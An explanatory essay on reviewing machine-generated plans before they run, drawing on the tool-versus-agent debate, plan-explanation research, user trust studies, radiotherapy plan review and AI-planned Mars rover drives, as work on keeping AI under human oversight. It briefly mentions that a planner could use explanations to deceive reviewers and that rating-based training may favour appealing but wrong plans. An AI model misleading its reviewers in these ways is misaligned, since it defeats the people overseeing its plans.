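# Inspecting a complete machine-generated plan before any step runs

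## What a fixed plan is and why it can be read in advance

A fixed plan is a finite list of actions that a person or program chooses before the first action begins and does not change in response to anything observed during the run. A driving route is a fixed plan if the driver keeps to it. So is a script of computer commands, or a project schedule that a language model (a program that generates text in response to a request) writes for a human team. Because the whole list exists before anything happens, a person can read it, simulate it, check it against written rules, and approve or refuse it as a whole. Several writers on the safety of artificial intelligence have proposed that people take help from very capable machines in roughly this way, by asking for a plan and inspecting it before deciding whether anyone should carry it out.

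An agent, by contrast, chooses each action based on what it has observed so far. When moving files, for example, it checks the result of each copy before choosing its next step. Its future actions depend on observations that nobody has made yet, so there is no list of them to inspect. A person can still inspect the agent's rule for choosing actions beforehand, if that rule is readable. A plan with its branches written out ("if the copy fails, stop") is somewhere between a fixed plan and an agent.

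### The parts of a plan

The planner is the system that produces a plan. The executor is the person, program or machine that carries it out, and the reviewer is the person or program that inspects it and accepts or rejects it. One party may hold two of these roles; an administrator who reads a script and then runs it is both reviewer and executor. Inspecting a plan in advance is useful only if the executor waits for the reviewer's decision.

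The terms for describing a plan's content come from automated planning, an old branch of AI research. The state is the set of facts about the world that matter to the plan at a given moment. A step's precondition is what must be true for the step to work as described, and its effect is what it changes in the state.

Take a company that wants to move its customer records from an old server to a new one, with backups and an audit set up as part of the same job. A planner returns five steps:

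1. Copy the database to a new server.
2. Point the website at the new server.
3. Write nightly backups to folder F.
4. Delete the old server.
5. Give an outside auditor read access to folder F.

The planner here might be a language model that received the request in a sentence or two, the executor a script, and the reviewer the person responsible for the customer records. The state includes which machines exist, what data each one holds, where the website looks for its records, and who may open which folder. Step 1 has the precondition that both machines are running and the new one has enough room, and its effect is that the database exists in two places. Step 2 changes only where the website looks. None of this appears in the list of steps. If the planner doesn't write the preconditions and effects alongside the steps, the reviewer has to supply them from general knowledge of servers, which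 is a good part of the work of inspection.

### How much there is to read

A fixed plan of *n* steps has *n* actions to read. For an agent the count is quite different. Suppose it also takes *n* actions, and after each one it receives one of *k* possible observations. It takes its first action having seen nothing, which makes one situation. Before the second action it may have seen any of *k* things, before the third any of *k*² sequences, and before the last any of *k*ⁿ⁻¹. The number of situations in which it must choose is the sum of these:

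1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹ = (*k*ⁿ − 1)/(*k* − 1)

If there are two possible observations after each step (it worked or it didn't), a twenty-step plan that branches on every observation contains 1,048,575 choices, while a fixed plan has twenty lines. A reviewer who spent one second on each choice would need about twelve days without sleep. With three possible observations, there are more than 1.7 billion choices. A five-step job has only 31 choices, compared with five lines in the fixed plan, so the argument is stronger for longer jobs.

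In any one run the agent passes through only twenty of its million situations, but nobody knows beforehand which twenty. The formula gives an upper bound, because it counts every history as a separate case, and in practice many histories will call for the same action.

The counting argument proves very little about an agent whose rule exists as short, clear code, because a reviewer can read the rule without listing every run it could produce. "Copy each file; if the copy differs from the original, try again; after three failures, stop" covers an enormous number of possible runs in one line. Ten lines of code like this may well be easier to inspect than a fixed plan of ten thousand steps.

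It has more force against agents built on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from huge numbers of numerical weights adjusted by training. The weights contain no line such as "if the copy fails, stop". *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a long report on how advanced AI might develop, has a subsection titled "Deep-learning methods are opaque and may remain so". Deep learning is the training of large networks of this sort. Drexler holds that people can still limit what an opaque system does by restricting the information and resources that reach it, and that other trained systems may help to interpret its insides. A reviewer who knows which folders an agent can open knows something about its future actions, but far less than if they could read those actions in advance.

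The planner may be a neural network too. The main attraction of a fixed plan is that a reviewer can read it without having to interpret the network's weights. But the plan does not include the computation that led to it, so a reviewer who can see all twenty steps may have no idea why the plan contains them.

### Where the safety claim comes from

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) argued by telephone and email about a machine that only answers questions, an idea that was already some years old. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted the usefulness of the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that studied the dangers of machine intelligence. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer, defended it. Karnofsky asked why, if a computer could calculate what the world would look like after each possible action, its designers shouldn't have it only report the calculation.

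On 18 May Karnofsky sent Tallinn a few lines of code sketching a program that goes through every available action, predicts each outcome from a fixed body of data, scores the outcomes against what the user asked for, and keeps the action with the best score. The last line calls a function named report(), which Karnofsky pictured as something like the display in Google Maps. It would split the chosen action into its component parts and show predictions for different times and under different assumptions. The user could then add a constraint and ask again.

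Two of Tallinn's worries bear directly on plans. He thought that anyone could turn a reporting predictor into a system that acts by writing a trivial "master" program that keeps querying it and carries out whatever comes back. Karnofsky largely conceded this ("Probably though not definitely") and attributed the danger to greedy or malicious users. Tallinn was more deeply worried about the function that makes the predictions. He named it when Karnofsky asked which part of the code troubled him, and he later called it a rug with all the potential problems underneath. Karnofsky saw the function as a formula that turns data into a forecast, much as people think before they act, and could not see how evaluating it would interfere with the world. They never settled the point. Even if Karnofsky was right about interference, the report can be no better than the prediction it displays, and his sketch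 gives the prediction only as a single unexplained line.

A year later, Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) turned the sketch into a general contrast between tools and agents. The discussion post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the passage. Both a tool and an agent are first instructed to calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. The agent is then instructed to execute that action, whereas the tool is instructed to summarise the calculation for the user, including the action, its likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that would also score well.

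Karnofsky held that programmers can separate the two instructions in most or all modern software. Watson, IBM's quiz program, spoke its answers on *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have displayed its top candidates with their scores. He had an intuition that intelligence in general can be separated in the same way, but admitted he was not highly confident in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered the proposal at length in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*.

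A plan is fixed only if its list of steps cannot change. Karnofsky's tool does not yet meet this condition, because he distinguishes it only by the fact that it does not carry out the steps itself. Google Maps, for example, computes a new route when a driver misses a turning, and the directions the driver read at home no longer describe the journey. If a tool displays one action, waits for somebody to carry it out and then recalculates, its user can veto each step but cannot see the whole plan in advance. In one respect, Karnofsky's second objection comes close to the stricter idea, because the tool works from a fixed set of data and, where more data would help, outputs a suggestion that somebody collect them.

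The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related proposal in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of one chapter, he distinguishes oracles, which only answer questions, genies, which carry out a high-level command and then wait for another, and sovereigns, which act in the world on their own. A genie or a sovereign might show the user a preview of what it will do, and so of the command's likely outcome, before it acts. Bostrom also remarks that people who mean to confine a genie physically might do better to give it less access to the world and ask it for blueprints.

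The summary also raises a doubt about previews, because the future is so large that any preview must leave out nearly all of it. If the system has a mistaken picture of what its user values, it can't tell which of the omitted details would have changed the user's mind. A preview helps when the system's model marks some feature of the outcome as possibly unwelcome, but helps much less when the model is wrong. A preview of an outcome also differs from a list of actions, and a reviewer who has only one must infer the other, whereas Karnofsky's report() would have shown both.

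Drexler built a larger proposal on the same separation of advice from action. His 2019 report treats advanced AI as a collection of services, which the glossary entry *AI Services (CAIS)* defines as systems that deliver bounded results for some task with bounded resources in bounded time. Planning can be such a service. Drexler accepts that competition may well force people to hand decisions over to machines in missile guidance or financial trading, where speed decides the outcome, but he argues that people can keep control of strategy. A system that can make an excellent strategic decision can also suggest an excellent set of options, with their costs, benefits and risks, and people will usually have time to choose. An approved strategy can even provide for very fast responses. For example, American planners revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it allows for a swift counterstrike.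 The argument depends on Drexler's expectation that surprises will rarely require a superhumanly fast change of strategy, and he offers no measurement of how rare they will be.

In a later essay, Drexler called this arrangement an open agency. Generative models, which produce many different outputs on request, propose plans. People choose among the plans with the help of rival critics, and separate agents carry out the chosen actions under budgets and schedules. Drexler intends this for jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug, and would leave driving and board games to single agents.

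In Drexler's open agency, the plan should be visible because the planner and executor have separate roles, and the plan has to pass between them in a form the executor can use. "Plans are not Transformer activations", Drexler writes, meaning the numbers inside the type of network behind current language models. He says people may also be able to interpret the plan, "with caveats", and that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. His plans are not strictly fixed, because actions come in increments and monitoring leads to revisions, so the reviewer has a new list to inspect after each revision.

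### Three claims in one

Karnofsky, Bostrom and Drexler all promise that people can know what a machine will do before it does it. This promise combines at least three claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

A plan is visible if the reviewer can see every action before the first one begins. A fixed plan is visible almost by definition, and the counting argument shows only that the plan is visible.

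A reviewer can read a whole plan without understanding what each step does or what it is for. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong argued that an effective plan for a large goal would look like instructions to implement this algorithm, fund that laboratory and email a certain politician, or more likely still like a sequence of commands to type, rather than one alarming sentence. The reader then depends on the planner's own summary. Comparing several summaries does not help much, because the reader doesn't know what they summarize, and Armstrong thought spot checks were about the best available option. A commenter objected that this assumes a planner with long, opaque chains of inference, while many existing systems store their knowledge in a form people can read, and that simpler programs might monitor the more complex ones. Both kinds of system exist. Language models are closer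 to the kind Armstrong assumed, although they write their plans in words.

A reader can understand every step of a plan without knowing its consequences, such as what a politician will do after receiving an email. A commenter on Karnofsky's second objection illustrated this with a joke about a plan whose only step is visible and easy to understand. The user asks for peace on earth, the program displays an invitation to press Enter, and two years later there is nothing but sunshine and crickets.

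If the world can respond to each of twenty steps in two ways, it can take 1,048,576 different courses, whether or not anything observes them. The agent's choices multiplied because it takes account of those responses. A fixed plan ignores them, so it is shorter, but the world is just as unpredictable. To work out the plan's consequences, a reviewer needs a world model, which is a description of how steps change the state. Tallinn's suspect function, the one that did the predicting, contained such a model.

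People can understand a plan's steps and learn its consequences in either order. An administrator can learn a good deal about what a thousand-line script does by running it on a spare copy of the company's machines and checking the result, without following the script at all, while another may follow every line but be wrong about the machines.

The plan for the customer records is visible at a glance, and most people who have run a website would probably say they understand it. Fewer could confidently describe the state of the company after step 5, because the list contains almost nothing about the machines or the people who depend on them. Tests therefore need to establish whether a reviewer can still take in the whole list when it is long, whether people who read a plan notice what is wrong with it, and how much of what will happen anyone can work out before the first step.

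## Reading a plan: what reviewers need and how well they judge

The five steps for moving the customer records do not include the request that prompted them. A reviewer who sees only the steps knows that step 4 deletes a server, but can't tell whether anybody wanted it deleted. If the plan is shown with the request, the reviewer can see that the company asked for a move, backups and an audit, and can ask whether "move" was meant to include deleting the server.

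The reviewer also needs the starting state that the planner assumed. Step 1 copies "the database", which is fine if the old server holds one database but disastrous by step 4 if it holds two. Preconditions and effects matter too, because they let a reader trace the plan by hand and prompt checks that a bare list of steps does not. If step 4 has the precondition "the new copy is complete", a careful reader will look for the earlier step that makes this true and find that step 1 makes a copy but no step checks it.

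A reviewer who sees only the winning plan also doesn't know which alternatives the planner rejected. For example, keeping the old server for another month might cost forty pounds and make every mistake in the move reversible. Many reviewers would pay that if they knew it was an option. Karnofsky's tool would have helped here by listing other high-scoring actions next to the best one.

Each step also has to be concrete enough that the executor has little left to decide. "Give an outside auditor read access" leaves open which auditor, through which account and for how long, so whoever approves the step approves those choices without seeing them. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), a language model wrote plans in words and then turned each main step into a command. The researchers scored the plans out of five. Of 717 runs that started from a plan with full marks, 235 still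 ended in a wrong result. In nearly half of these failures, at least one command had a wrong detail, and in nearly all the others, the model failed to produce a valid command at some point.

One of the plans that received full marks, for a holiday in Japan, included a step asking the user to choose a route. In fully automatic runs there was no user to ask, and the executor usually took a route that did not fit the request. Although the text of the plan was fixed, the commands did not exist until the run, so nobody could have read them beforehand.

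### When a plan puzzles its reader

A reader may have all of this and still find a plan baffling, because the reader and the planner are working from different world models. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) bases its account of explanation on this kind of mismatch. Earlier planning systems mostly explained a plan in terms of the planner's own model, which helps few people besides experts who already know that model.

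The paper's example is Fetch, a mobile robot that may topple over if it drives without first tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. Its plan for carrying a block to another place has four steps: pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, and put down the block. A person who doesn't know that the robot may topple sees no reason for the second step. Telling them that the arm must be tucked before the robot moves is enough to make sense of the plan.

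The definition is short. Write *P* for the planner's world model and *R* for the reader's. Let cost(π, *M*) be the total cost of plan π according to model *M*, counted as infinite if π fails to reach the goal in that model, and let best(*M*) be the lowest cost of any plan in *M*. A plan needs explaining when

cost(π, *P*) = best(*P*), but cost(π, *R*) > best(*R*).

In words, the planner's model makes π the best available plan, while the reader's model makes it look wasteful or broken. A complete explanation is a set of corrections *E* to the reader's model, each of them true in the planner's model, such that

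cost(π, *R* + *E*) = best(*R* + *E*).

Chakraborti and colleagues mainly look for the smallest such explanation *E*. A program finds it by applying ever larger sets of corrections to the reader's model and stopping at the first corrected model in which no other plan beats π. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives almost the same definition.

How much reading this saves depends on the problem. Chakraborti and colleagues simulated an uninformed reader by randomly corrupting a planner's model. The reader needed only two or three corrections in block-stacking puzzles with ten differences between the models, but four or five in a delivery problem with five differences. Finding the corrections also takes longer as the differences increase. On one stacking puzzle, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

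The smallest explanation can also stop working when the reader learns more about the planner's model. Fetch's reader now knows that moving requires a tucked arm. If this person later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, but doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically, the plan will again look wrong because it seems to lack a step for lowering the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues define a longer kind of explanation that stays valid whatever else the reader learns about the model. For Fetch, it contains two facts. There may also be several smallest explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

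A more basic difficulty for reviewers is that reconciliation moves the reader's model towards the planner's, and the planner's model may be the wrong one. Suppose the administrator asks why step 4 deletes the old server at once, and the answer is that its lease ends on Friday. That one fact makes the plan sensible, and the administrator can check it by looking up the lease. But if the lease really runs until December and nobody checks, the administrator will have dropped a justified doubt because of the explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues do allow the person to dispute the correction and have the planner's model changed instead. They also note that if the corrections need not be true in the planner's model, a planner could use the same method to deceive people.

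So I would treat these explanations as a list of claims to check, which is a different job from making a plan acceptable. 

A reviewer can take each correction in turn and find out whether it is true of the actual machines.

Readers can also ask about alternatives directly. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns a question such as "why not keep the old server?" into an extra constraint on the planning problem. The planner must then solve the problem without step 4, and the reader can compare the two plans. This doesn't require knowing what the reader believes, whereas the 2017 method assumes that the program has the reader's whole model in the same formal language as the planner's.

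Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the theory on people a year later in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation - An Empirical Study*. In a mock search-and-rescue mission, a robot had an up-to-date map and its commander had an old one. Participants first played the robot and explained its route by marking changes on the commander's map. Those with no limit mostly marked every difference, while those who had to be brief mostly marked the smallest sufficient set, as the theory would suggest. Many also added their own notes, some of which compared the route with the alternatives.

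Another 27 people then played the commander and judged whether each route was the best possible or merely workable. Those who asked for an explanation usually judged correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. Participants faced a heavy penalty for accepting a route that the robot could not follow, but the set contained no such route. The study therefore can't show whether explanations of this kind help anyone catch a bad plan, though it does support the claim that people understand them.

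### Plausible plans for everyday errands

He and colleagues did include bad plans. They recruited 248 people online and gave each six errands to complete with an assistant in a simulated environment. The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model by 2025, and three of its six plans were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan before it ran, some could approve or change each command during the run, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

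A reader could have found these flaws. Participants first completed a tutorial explaining that the assistant turns each main step into exactly one command. The currency plan put two trades into one main step, so the assistant carried out only the first. The credit card plan lacked a step for looking up the full card number. The television repair plan ended with a step that matched none of the available commands, and in the sample run the assistant sent the repair request twice.

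| Errand | Plan quality before editing (out of 5) | Average quality in the two groups that could edit | Share of participants whose trust matched plan quality, across the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trades | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 | 11–27% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 and 2.9 | 11–21% |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 | 3–10% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 | 80–97% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 | 82–90% |
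| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.7 | 75–85% |

Editing improved the currency plan a little and made all three sound plans worse. Across the six errands, editing lowered plan quality slightly but significantly. People who edited also reported more mental effort and less confidence in the plan.

The last column suggests that participants trusted most plans regardless of quality, rather than judging sound plans well and flawed ones badly. Trust "matched" when a participant trusted a full-mark plan or distrusted any other. In the two groups that could not edit, participants trusted both sound and flawed plans about 87 per cent of the time. Somebody who trusted every plan without reading it would have matched on half of the errands, and the average in every group was 50 or 51 per cent.

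The measure is a little unfair to the participants, because they had to predict the outcome, while He and colleagues scored them against the quality of the plan's text, which did not always match the outcome. The flawed credit card plan led to a correct result in 78 per cent of fully automatic runs, so trusting it was not foolish. The text of the Japan plan was perfect, so trust in it counted as well placed, but the plan succeeded in only 6 per cent of such runs. Trust in the currency plan cannot be defended this way, because that plan never succeeded without editing.

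He and colleagues suspect that the plans looked plausible. All the plans had a clear numbered structure and covered most of the request. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it, because it did not vary how plausible the plans looked. A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it would also write at least as well.

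### Plans a reader can trace

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) was a smaller study in which people did better. Thirty participants read plans for a robot with two grippers to move balls between rooms, and accepted or rejected each one. They saw two plans in each of four conditions, so the best possible score in a condition was 2. They averaged 1.76 on plans from Fast Downward, a classical solver that searches systematically for a valid plan, and 1.52 on plans from the language model GPT-4o. When the GPT-4o plans came with explanations, the average rose to 1.76. When participants could pick a line and have the model rewrite the plan from there, it was 1.38.

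Participants scored 1.76 on the language model's plans with explanations and 1.52 without them, but this gain is no evidence that explanations helped them check plans independently. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and each one stated whether the plan was right, for example that it was wrong because the robot never moved ball 4. Participants read the explanation before giving their verdict, whereas they judged the plans without explanations before learning the answer. The study therefore can't show that explanations make people as good at judging a language model's plans as a solver's. Oddly, about one judgement in eight still contradicted the answer on the screen, which kept the score below the maximum of 2.

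The comparison with the solver has a different problem, which is that all of the solver's plans were correct but only half of the language model's were. A participant who accepted every plan without reading it would have scored 2 on the solver's plans and 1 on the language model's. The solver's higher score may therefore not reflect how readable its plans are, and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.071).

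The plain 1.52 is probably the most interesting number, because it is well above the 1 that blind acceptance or coin-tossing would earn, so these readers were telling good plans from bad. In this puzzle a reader has the goal, the complete starting state and a handful of simple actions with obvious effects, and can follow each ball from room to room. He and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had to know things about the assistant's commands that were not in the plan. The two studies differ in many other ways, including the bonuses and the warnings that plans might be wrong, so the comparison is only suggestive.

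The drop to 1.38 after rewriting could be due to chance (*p* = 0.285). Participants' trust in the planner was, if anything, slightly higher in that condition, although the same model wrote the new plan and half of the plans were still wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that people assumed a revised plan must be a corrected one. They also worry that training models on human ratings may favour plans that appeal to people over correct ones.

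### Physicists who review plans for a living

The participants in both studies were amateurs. Radiotherapy has professional plan reviewers, and researchers have spent years measuring what they miss. Software uses a scan of the patient, with the tumour and nearby organs outlined, to compute how the beams should deliver the dose. A medical physicist reviews this plan before the patient receives any radiation. *Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning* cites a 2009 estimate of about 270 steps between the first consultation and treatment, about 100 of them in planning, and the physicist has to check the details across several computer systems.

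Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, gave eight physicists ten automatically generated plans each, five with deliberate errors. The physicists found 27 of the 40 errors (68 per cent). Two weeks later they reviewed ten new plans with a 90-item checklist and found 35 of 40 (88 per cent). Some of that gain may come from practice, since everyone used the checklist second. In a follow-up, the researchers randomly assigned trainees to work with or without a shorter checklist. Those with it found 70 per cent of the errors, compared with 53 per cent for those without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

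These rates are typical. Nealon and colleagues cite earlier studies by Gopan, in which physicists' checks found 67 per cent of 113 errors, and by Ford, in which they found 63 per cent. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes a study in which physicians reviewing cases together in meetings did no better, finding 55 per cent of simulated errors.

Reviewers miss some kinds of error more often than others. Without the checklist, the physicists in Nealon and colleagues' study caught a quarter of the plans whose overall dose level was too high or too low. None of the trainees without a checklist noticed when the plan treated the wrong region around the tumour. Both groups were best at finding a misplaced reference point or beam centre, which the planning software's report displays clearly.

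An error in what the planner assumed can be even harder to catch. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, tested a system in which a person enters the prescribed dose and the safety margin around the target, and software does everything else. Five physicists reviewed twenty prostate plans. Two plans had the wrong dose, and four had a margin of 3 millimetres where the written instructions required 4 to 6. The software had met its dose targets for the volume it was given, but when measured on the correct volume, the median dose reaching 98 per cent of the prostate target was 56.2 gray (the unit of absorbed dose), below the required 57.

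The physicists were fairly good at spotting the wrong doses. The abstract gives a detection rate of 80 per cent, but the rate appears somewhat lower in the results, where four of the five physicists spotted wrong doses in the first round and three of the five did in the second. Nobody flagged a correct dose as wrong.

The five physicists judged the margins poorly. Two never commented on them and missed all four errors. The other three caught all four but also rejected many correct margins. Of the sixteen plans with correct margins, one physicist passed about ten, another five, and the third only two. Their catching every error is therefore weak evidence that they could tell correct margins from wrong ones. The physicists explained that margins are three-dimensional and awkward to measure by hand, and that redrawing them in different software gives slightly different shapes.

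In half of the plans, the researchers had even flagged a wrong margin by ending the outlined region's name in "NonStandardMargin". This made no difference, apparently because the reviewers did not expect to find that information there. Court and colleagues had also withheld the form on which the margin was entered, because they assumed that busy reviewers often don't consult it. The sample is small and comes from one hospital, but it is a good example of how a plan can look right because it correctly carries out a request that was itself wrong.

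Adding reviewers may help less than expected, because they may miss the same errors. If one physicist finds 63 per cent of errors, two equally good physicists would find 86 per cent and three would find 95 per cent, but only if they missed errors independently. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, a final set of plans contained a single error, some missing slices of the scan, and every reviewing physicist missed it. More reviewers with the same habits would not have helped. Ford found that 97 per cent of errors were caught before reaching the patient when the physicist's review was combined with other kinds of check, including measurements of the beam.

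### One approval or many small ones

In the same hazard test, five radiation therapists had to approve scans before planning could begin. One of them noticed every error, said so aloud and clearly understood the danger, but approved all the scans anyway because of distractions in the room. Pressing the approve button can become automatic, even for a reviewer who has noticed a problem.

Habituation means responding less to something the more it is repeated. An assistant that asks permission before every command gives its user many chances to habituate. If only one request in a hundred should be refused, a user who approves them all without reading will be right 99% of the time, and the work will mostly go quickly and smoothly. Court and colleagues raise the same concern about safety alerts in planning software, which lose their effect once people tire of them.

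The two user studies were too short to show habits forming over months, but they contain some hints. In Chen and colleagues' study, average trust in the solver rose from 5.7 to 6.3 on a seven-point scale after participants had seen only two plans and learned that they were correct. In He and colleagues' study, people with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether a run had gone well, though the correlation was weak (−0.195) and experienced users may differ from others in many ways. Newcomers do intervene. The 124 participants who approved commands one at a time replaced a command or sent a written correction 699 times, nearly once per errand.

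Reviewers are interrupted less often when they approve a whole plan at once than when they approve each step. Suppose an administrator runs five twenty-step jobs a day. Approving each step means a hundred decisions, which take a little over eight minutes at five seconds each. In the same time, the administrator could spend a hundred seconds on each complete plan, with the goal and all the steps in view. The administrator might not spend that long, since people can approve plans by habit too, and a very long plan would need far more time.

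Approving a whole plan and approving each step also give an administrator different choices and information. An administrator who refuses the whole customer-records plan still has a working website on the old server. One who approves each step and stops at step 4 has already moved the website, but can inspect the new copy before deciding whether to delete the old one. An administrator who approves the whole plan in advance has to guess how the copy will turn out.

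He and colleagues' results show the same trade-off in two of the errands. The plan for the currency trades left out a trade. Participants who could only approve commands couldn't add it, and none succeeded, while 10 to 13 per cent of those who could edit the plan did. For the trip to Japan, the plan was fine, but the assistant made a mistake during the run when it chose a route. Of the participants who approved individual commands, 22 or 23 per cent succeeded, compared with only 3 to 6 per cent of those who didn't. Across all six errands, neither editing the plan nor approving commands made a significant difference to the success rate, which stayed between 47 and 56 per cent.

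## Simulating a plan before it runs

Whoever approves a whole plan has to predict the state each step will leave for the next. People can do this in their heads for five steps. A simulator does it by applying the steps in order to a written description of the state and recording what each one changes, without affecting the real servers.

The program needs the starting state, the list of steps, the precondition and effects of each step, and the goal. It then proceeds as follows:

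1. Record the assumed starting state.
2. Take the next step and check whether its precondition is true in the current state. If it is false, stop and report the failure.
3. If it is true, apply the step's effects, leave every other fact alone, and record the new state.
4. Go back to 2 until no steps remain.
5. Test whether the goal is true in the last state.

Suppose the customer records database takes up 40 gigabytes. Both servers are running, and the new one has 100 gigabytes free. The website reads from the old server, folder F is on a separate storage machine, and the auditor has an account but can't open F. Suppose also that the reviewer knows all this for certain, and that nothing except the plan changes anything.

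| Step | Precondition | True? | Facts that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the database to a new server | Both servers are running and the new one has 40 GB free | Yes | The new server also holds the database |
| 2. Point the website at the new server | The new server is running and holds the database | Yes | The website reads from the new server |
| 3. Write nightly backups to folder F | F exists and the new server holds the database | Yes | Nightly backups go to F |
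| 4. Delete the old server | The new server holds the database and the website does not read from the old one | Yes | The old server no longer exists |
| 5. Give the auditor read access to F | F exists and the auditor has an account | Yes | The auditor can read F |
| Goal | The website reads from the new server, backups go to F, and the auditor can read F | Yes | |

The plan passes. If the planner had put step 4 before step 2, the simulator would have stopped at the deletion, because the website would still have been reading from the old server. A careful reader would probably spot that error in a five-step plan too, but the simulator would detect it just as reliably on line 4,000 of a longer one.

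A plan of *n* steps takes one pass of *n* checks, plus the test of the goal. This is so cheap because the start is known and each step has only one possible outcome, so there is only ever one current state. (If the start is uncertain, the simulator has to follow several states at once.)

### The classical validator

The standard program for this is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox built for an international planning competition (*VAL*, 2004). It checked several thousand plans from the competing planners. VAL reads plans written in PDDL, a common language that planning researchers use to state preconditions, effects and goals.

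Their definitions match the method above. A plan is executable if every step's precondition holds in the state that the earlier steps produce. It is valid if it is executable and the goal holds at the end. The server plan without step 5 would be executable but not valid, since every step would work but the auditor would still be locked out. An executable plan produces exactly one sequence of states, called its trace. The server plan's trace has six states, and a reviewer can look at any of them or have a program check rules against all of them.

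Some things go wrong between two recorded states. Howey and colleagues give the example of a step that lasts from *t* = 0 to *t* = 3 and requires

*t*⁴ − 3*t* + 1 > 0

the whole time. The left-hand side is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, so a simulator that checks only the two ends will pass the step. At *t* = 1, however, it is −1. VAL avoids this mistake by working out where the curve crosses zero. Howey and colleagues needed this for Beagle 2, a British Mars lander whose battery charged from sunlight while other activities drained it. The charge could dip below the safe minimum early in a stretch of work and recover later.

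VAL can also explain why a plan fails. If a plan starts a factory machine that nobody has switched on, VAL reports that the machine must be on at that point. VAL generally leaves the choice of fix to the human planner, who then submits a new plan and runs the check again.

### Two drives on Mars

A radio signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can approve a rover's movements one at a time. Human drivers have instead planned each route in advance and sent it to the rover. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover followed routes planned by Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover, described the drives in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), and Anthropic described them in *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

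Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, identified boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and plotted a series of waypoints, which are fixed places where the Mars rover starts a new set of instructions. Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, revised its draft, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language.

JPL's engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the kind of readings a spacecraft sends back to Earth. JPL says they did this to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route, and that Perseverance's team uses it every day. The engineers made only minor changes to the plans. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first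 day and 246 on the second.

Anthropic describes one of those changes, at a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Ground-level pictures were clearer than the orbital images there, and the drivers divided that part of the route more finely. According to Anthropic, Claude had not seen the ground-level pictures. JPL, however, writes that the AI used "the same imagery and data that human planners rely on". These statements are hard to reconcile, because Anthropic also says that human drivers normally combine orbital images with pictures from the rover's own cameras. JPL may have meant only the orbital imagery and data.

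If Anthropic's account is right, the correction came from people who knew more about the starting state than the planner did. Anthropic credits the pictures and the drivers, and doesn't mention the simulation flagging anything at that spot. A simulator that took its terrain from the same orbital data would have been unlikely to flag anything there.

The approved commands also did not specify the rover's exact path. Perseverance's navigation system, AutoNav, steers around obstacles between waypoints. JPL's animation of the second drive shows the rover evaluating several possible paths just ahead of it, and a map shows the planned and actual routes as separate lines. The engineers had therefore inspected a fixed list of waypoints and left the short stretches between them to AutoNav.

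Two successful drives show that the procedure can work. They provide little evidence of how many bad routes the digital twin would catch, because neither JPL nor Anthropic reports any error that the twin found.

### What the model leaves out

The server plan passed because the table lists so few facts. However many preconditions a modeller writes down, someone else can think of one more, a difficulty known as the qualification problem. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, illustrated it with a puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals have to cross a river in a small boat. Someone who dislikes the solution can object that the boat may leak or have no oars. If the puzzle-setter rules this out, the objector can suggest that a sea monster may swallow the boat.

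McCarthy responded with circumscription, a formal rule for assuming that the listed facts are all the relevant ones. *Circumscription* calls conclusions reached this way conjectures. A program that has made a plan from them might carry it out at once or first look for further facts that would change the plan.

Step 1 of the server plan has many unlisted preconditions. The account that makes the copy must have permission to read the entire database, the two machines must run compatible software, and the connection must last until the copy is complete. The simulator doesn't check these preconditions because they aren't in the table.

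A step's list of effects can also be incomplete. Suppose the old server also runs a small program that emails customers their invoices every night, but the only effect listed for step 4 is that the old server no longer exists. The simulator leaves every unlisted fact unchanged, so its final state will still include "invoices go out every night", which will be false. Researchers call this the ramification problem, because actions have indirect effects that nobody can list in full. The rule of leaving unlisted facts unchanged is hard to drop, because each step would then have to list everything it does *not* change.

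A modeller can fill part of the gap with general rules. With the rule "a program stops when its machine is deleted", the simulator could infer that the invoices will stop, provided the state also records that the invoice program runs on the old server.

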